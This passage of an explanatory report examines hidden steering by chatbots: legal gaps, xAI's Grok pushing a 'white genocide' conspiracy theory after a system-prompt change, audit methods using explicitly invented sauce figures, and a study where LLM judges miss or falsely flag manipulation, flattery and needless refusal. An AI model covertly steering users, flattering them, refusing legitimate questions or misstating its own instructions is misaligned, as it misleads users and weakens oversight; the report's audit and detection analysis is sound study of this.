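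California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. A chatbot that openly calls itself an AI complies, whatever it recommends. In 2025 Utah passed a law that addresses hidden promotion more directly, but it covers only mental health chatbots. If such a chatbot promotes a product in conversation, it must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or agreement behind it.

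### The gaps that remain

| Law | Paid sauce recommendation | Slanted summary nobody ordered |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably allowed, because the harm is small | Probably allowed, for the same reason |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Requires only a notice that the user is dealing with AI | Requires at most a notice about AI |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| EU consumer law | Requires disclosure of the commercial purpose | Generally does not apply |
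| US federal consumer law | Probably requires disclosure of the payment | Generally does not apply |
| California's bot law | Satisfied if the chatbot says it is a bot | Generally does not apply |

The law is therefore strongest where someone has paid to promote a product. Even there, it mostly requires disclosure, and the labels in Salvi and colleagues' study left most of the chatbot's influence intact. A company could label the sauce as sponsored and still have its chatbot describe every other brand in flat, discouraging terms. Consumer law might prohibit those descriptions if they misled people about the other brands, but they could all be true.

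A slanted summary is largely unregulated when nobody has paid for it. Requiring companies to disclose intent wouldn't help with the default GPT-4o summaries, because there was no intent behind the slant. A company could instead publish the effect it had measured, and it would have to name the baseline. For example, it could say that readers of its summaries ended up slightly more liberal than readers of Wikipedia.

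Hidden political instructions fall between these cases. Suppose a chatbot's owner, without being paid, used the system prompt to make it argue against users' economic views, as in Kalla's experiment. Article 50 would require only the AI notice. Regulation 2024/900 might apply if the owner was trying to influence an election or legislation, because its definition of political advertising also covers a company's in-house activities, but an authority would need evidence of that aim. In the sauce company's case the authority could look for a contract, whereas here the evidence might be a single sentence in a system prompt that users never see and the owner can delete.

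## Checking deployed systems for hidden steering, 2025 to 2026

Enforcing a law against hidden steering requires finding the steering first. In May 2025, users of one chatbot found it within hours. Most cases would probably take a deliberate search, and how much investigators can prove depends on what they are allowed to see.

### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. This is a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the target of an organised extermination.

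xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement, which IT-Online quotes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt had got around xAI's review process. The company had given a similar explanation in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

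xAI didn't name the person responsible or disclose the exact change. Grok itself told users that it had instructions to treat the theory as real and to bring it up even in reply to unrelated questions. That fits what people saw, but a chatbot can invent an account of its own instructions. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

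The company promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and new checks on prompt changes. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can now compare versions and look for an added sentence about politics. But they have to trust that Grok is using the published prompt, and reading the prompt won't reveal a bias that comes from training.

Users discovered this steering because it was clumsy. Someone who asks about sport and gets an answer about South Africa can tell that something is wrong without comparing answers. A slant in answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to notice, because each user would have seen only one answer, and it would have been on topic. Publicly known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common hidden steering is.

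### How an outside audit works

An outsider can look for less obvious steering by asking a chatbot pairs of questions that differ in only one respect. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for a score out of five for a proof of Pythagoras' theorem by a student called Mike, then submits the same proof under the name Maria. If Mike gets 5 and Maria gets 4.5, the gap must come from either the name or chance.

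A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor has to ask repeatedly. Suppose an auditor suspects that a recipe app favours one brand of tomato sauce. She describes a jar by its price, ingredients and high salt content, and asks whether to use it in a lasagne or make a sauce from scratch. She gives the jar the suspected sponsor's name in half of her questions and a rival's name in the other half. The rival is her baseline, and a different baseline could give a different result, as with political summaries.

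She writes 40 questions about different dishes and sends each version five times, which produces 200 answers for each brand. An assistant replaces the brand names with a blank before anyone reads the answers, so that the readers' own suspicions can't affect the count. The invented results are:

| What the readers counted | Sponsor's name on the jar | Rival's name on the jar | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
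|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the jar | 124 of 200 (62%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 17 points | 7 to 27 |
| Left out the high salt content | 48 of 200 (24%) | 22 of 200 (11%) | 13 points | 6 to 20 |
| Added a caveat, such as "taste it first" | 30 of 200 (15%) | 58 of 200 (29%) | −14 points | −22 to −6 |
| Average number of words about the jar (SD of 30) | 64 | 41 | 23 words | 17 to 29 |

For the percentages, the interval comes from this formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of answers for each brand:

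**(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]**

For the recommendations, the 95% interval is 0.17 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or roughly 7 to 27 percentage points. This formula treats all 400 answers as independent, but the five answers to each question tend to resemble one another, so a careful auditor would also calculate the interval from the 40 pairs of questions.

The last three rows matter because a chatbot can also favour a brand in how it describes the products, as the book-selling chatbots did. But if the auditor tested 20 brands that the app treated identically, she should expect about one of the 20 intervals to exclude zero by chance. She should therefore preregister the brand and the measures she will rely on.

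Her results would show that the app treats the two names differently, but not that anyone paid for this. The underlying model might have learned to praise the brand from its training text. If she knows which model the app uses, she can send that model the same questions without the app's instructions. If the gap in recommendations then shrinks to 3 points (52% compared with 49%), the other 14 points probably come from something the app added. But the interval for that 14-point figure runs from just above zero to about 28 points, so she would want more answers before accusing anyone.

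She would need about 1,560 answers for each brand to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recommendations from 45% to 50%. Collecting that many is easy, since a computer can ask the questions. Knowing what to ask is harder, because an audit of tomato sauce doesn't show how the app treats olive oil.

### Automated judges and ten hidden intentions

An automated detector might help with that problem by reading ordinary answers and flagging suspicious ones, whatever the subject. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether current methods can do this. Their paper first appeared in January, and a later revision added a newer model. They define hidden intentions as covert agendas in a model's outputs that can manipulate what users believe or do, and they sort them into ten categories:

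- **Strategic vagueness:** hedging so heavily that the answer makes no claim anyone could check.
- **Authority bias:** claiming expertise or credentials without justification.
- **Safetyism:** refusing or moralising in response to legitimate questions.
- **Simulated consensus:** inventing agreement, as in "most people think".
- **Unsafe coding:** offering insecure program code for the sake of speed or convenience.
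- **Commercial manipulation:** promoting products without disclosing the interest behind the promotion.
- **Political manipulation:** favouring one ideology and playing down others.
- **Selective personalisation:** repeating users' own beliefs back to them, or flattering them.
- **Emotional manipulation:** using fear, guilt, urgency or artificial closeness.
- **Disinformation and bias:** stating false or slanted information with confidence.

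Srivastav and colleagues accept that such behaviour can emerge from training without anyone wanting it, so "intention" is misleading in some cases. For example, a model that hedges too much may be badly trained.

The researchers looked for each category in three publicly available models, using five questions designed to provoke it. Every model produced at least one example. This shows that the behaviours exist, but not how common they are, and some of the examples aren't very covert. In one, Grok 3 mocked a user for ordering a family-size pizza, which the user would almost certainly have noticed. In another, a very small DeepSeek model wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet" when asked to compare two makes of car, which may have been a garbled sentence rather than deliberate steering.

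To test detectors, the researchers needed answers that they knew did or did not show the unwanted behaviour. They instructed two small, unmodified models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B, to produce it when a question touched on a chosen topic. They generated 400 answers for each category, half with the behaviour and half without. People checked a tenth of the labels and found them reliable. The steering was overt and each conversation had only one exchange, so the test should have been easier than checking a real product.

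Simple classifiers, which learn to recognise patterns in labelled examples, often failed when the same behaviour appeared in a new context. They also flagged harmless answers that resembled manipulative ones in style or vocabulary. The researchers then used LLMs as judges. Sometimes they told the judge which category to look for, and sometimes they asked only whether the answer contained any manipulation. Four of the judges performed as follows, on average over the ten categories:

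| Judge | Missed, when told the category | False alarms, when told the category | Missed, when not told | False alarms, when not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

Without a category to look for, OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. Giving the judge all ten definitions at once helped less than naming the right category, and o3 still missed a third of the manipulative answers.

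Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. An answer that the researchers had labelled harmless for one category could have contained another kind of manipulation, such as false authority in an answer about politics. This can't explain the misses, because the researchers had deliberately produced the behaviour in those answers.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models do not close the gap, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that detection is hard now. When not told the category, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. Most of the other judges date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger models.

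The judges also read each answer on its own, which severely limited what they could detect. In the sauce audit, a reader who saw a single answer recommending the jar would have no reason to suspect it, because the app also recommended the rival 45% of the time. The slant appears only when someone compares many answers. Srivastav and colleagues list audits that cover many interactions as future work.

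### Why most alarms can be false

Half of the answers in the test contained manipulation. The share is probably far lower in ordinary use, so a larger proportion of alarms there would be false.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 100 of them (1%) are steered. A detector catches 90% of the steered answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
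| Steered answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. The detector makes few mistakes on any one answer, but there are 99 times as many harmless answers for it to make them on. Srivastav and colleagues use the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

**Share of flags that are right = (c × s) ÷ [c × s + f × (1 − s)]**

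Here s is the share of answers that are steered, c is the share of steered answers the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. In this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be right.

None of the four judges in the earlier table comes close to that. If 1% of answers were manipulative and the judges didn't know the category, about 14% of o3's flags would be correct, 7% of GPT-5.4's, 4% of GPT-4.1's and between 1% and 2% of Claude Opus 4's. These figures are approximate because they use each judge's average error rates.

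A second detector could check the answers that the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 77% of the answers that both flagged would be steered, though both would flag only 81% of all steered answers. But two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

Human reviewers could also read the flagged answers. In this example they would read 585 to find 90, which is manageable, but for a service that gives ten million answers a day, they would read 585,000 each day. The reviewers would also need to agree on what an unsteered answer looks like. Srivastav and colleagues consider this an unsolved research question, because the line between helpful advice and manipulation depends on the user and the situation.

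### What outsiders, auditors and developers can each establish

| Who is checking | What they can establish | What they can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who can only use the product | Whether it treats matched questions differently | Why it does so, and what answers other people get |
| An auditor who can see prompts and logs | Which instructions were in force, when they changed, what happens without them and how many users they affected | Which part of training produced a lean |
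| The developer | Whether a lean appeared after a particular stage of training | That the public should trust its findings |

A chatbot's answers about its instructions give outsiders only weak evidence of what those instructions contain, as in Grok's case. OpenAI tells its models to keep confidential instructions secret and to decline to confirm or deny that they contain a particular word. It says a model should lie only as a last resort, for example when even a refusal would reveal a secret.

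The company that runs a product may not see everything either. According to the Model Spec, OpenAI can add system messages that the makers of, for example, a recipe app don't know about. Some of its models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI shows users and app makers at most a summary of it.

An auditor with access to the system prompt can delete the sentence about the sauce, ask the same questions again and see whether the slant disappears. Even the unreliable detector from the previous example is useful here. It would flag 5.85% of answers with the sentence in place and 5% without it. About 11,100 answers from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even though 85% of the flags in the version with the sentence would be wrong. The auditor could then say that the sentence steers users, but not which answers it changed.

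Unlike invented questions, logs record what people really asked. An auditor could use logs from Kalla's experiment, for example, to count how often economic policy came up. But logs contain private conversations, so the auditor would need safeguards like the automated summaries that Sharma and colleagues used to study Claude.

A developer can trace a lean that comes from training by comparing the model before and after each stage, as Potter and colleagues did for one stage of Mixtral's training, or by looking for the training examples that produced the behaviour. The developer has the best evidence but also the strongest interest in a reassuring result.

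### What developers forbid and what operators may ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section called "Don't have an agenda", which forbids models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. Another rule forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. For example, if a user on the free plan is short of money and needs only quick coding hints, the model shouldn't push a subscription. OpenAI also says it will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

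Users can still ask for persuasion, so a model may argue that taxes are good if someone says, "Change my mind." It shouldn't write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or political posts aimed at the economic anxieties of people aged 18 to 25. In December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced further principles for users aged 13 to 17.

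Businesses that build on the model have a lot of freedom. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a shop tells its chatbot not to bring up competitors and to steer customers who ask about them towards the shop's own products, without disparaging the competitors. Customers can probably guess that a shop's chatbot will do this. In another example, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks for the model's view, the correct response is to argue against affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It adds that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies and could lead to action against the business.

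The rule against agendas therefore wouldn't by itself stop a recipe app from favouring a sponsor's sauce, because the agenda belongs to the app and its sponsor, not the model. OpenAI has promised more for ChatGPT, including the objectivity and the separation of advertisements from answers described earlier. It encourages but does not require other businesses to follow its transparency principles.

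*SpecEval* (2025) notes that Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles for their behaviour. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 says that Claude should influence beliefs only through legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. Businesses may give Claude a different name and personality, limit it to certain tasks and have it withhold some information, but they may not direct it to manipulate users against those users' interests, for instance by creating false urgency. It is a matter of judgement whether a paid mention of a good product would break that rule.

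In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities covered by its Frontier Safety Framework, which deals with severe risks from advanced models. The new threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. A slight preference for one sauce, or a strike summary that leaves readers a little more liberal, would fall far below this threshold. The framework does not address what a business may put in a system prompt.

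Published rules at least give outsiders something to test. If ChatGPT pushed a subscription on the user who was short of money, anyone could point to the rule it had broken. *SpecEval* is an attempt to check systematically whether models follow the guidelines their developers publish. OpenAI released its own test suite, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026, and reports that its newer models follow the Model Spec more closely than its older ones. It acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules, and that its current models still don't comply fully.

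The suite covers as many rules as possible with a few examples each, so it is better at finding common failures than rare ones. A model that passed 100 tests of a rule, chosen at random from real conversations, could still break that rule in up to about 3% of conversations, three times the share of steered answers in the detector example.

None of these developers' documents gives outside auditors a right to see the system prompts that other businesses write. The law may let an authority demand them in some cases, but a researcher who suspects the recipe app of hidden steering still has to test its answers repeatedly, for example by asking about lasagne 400 times.
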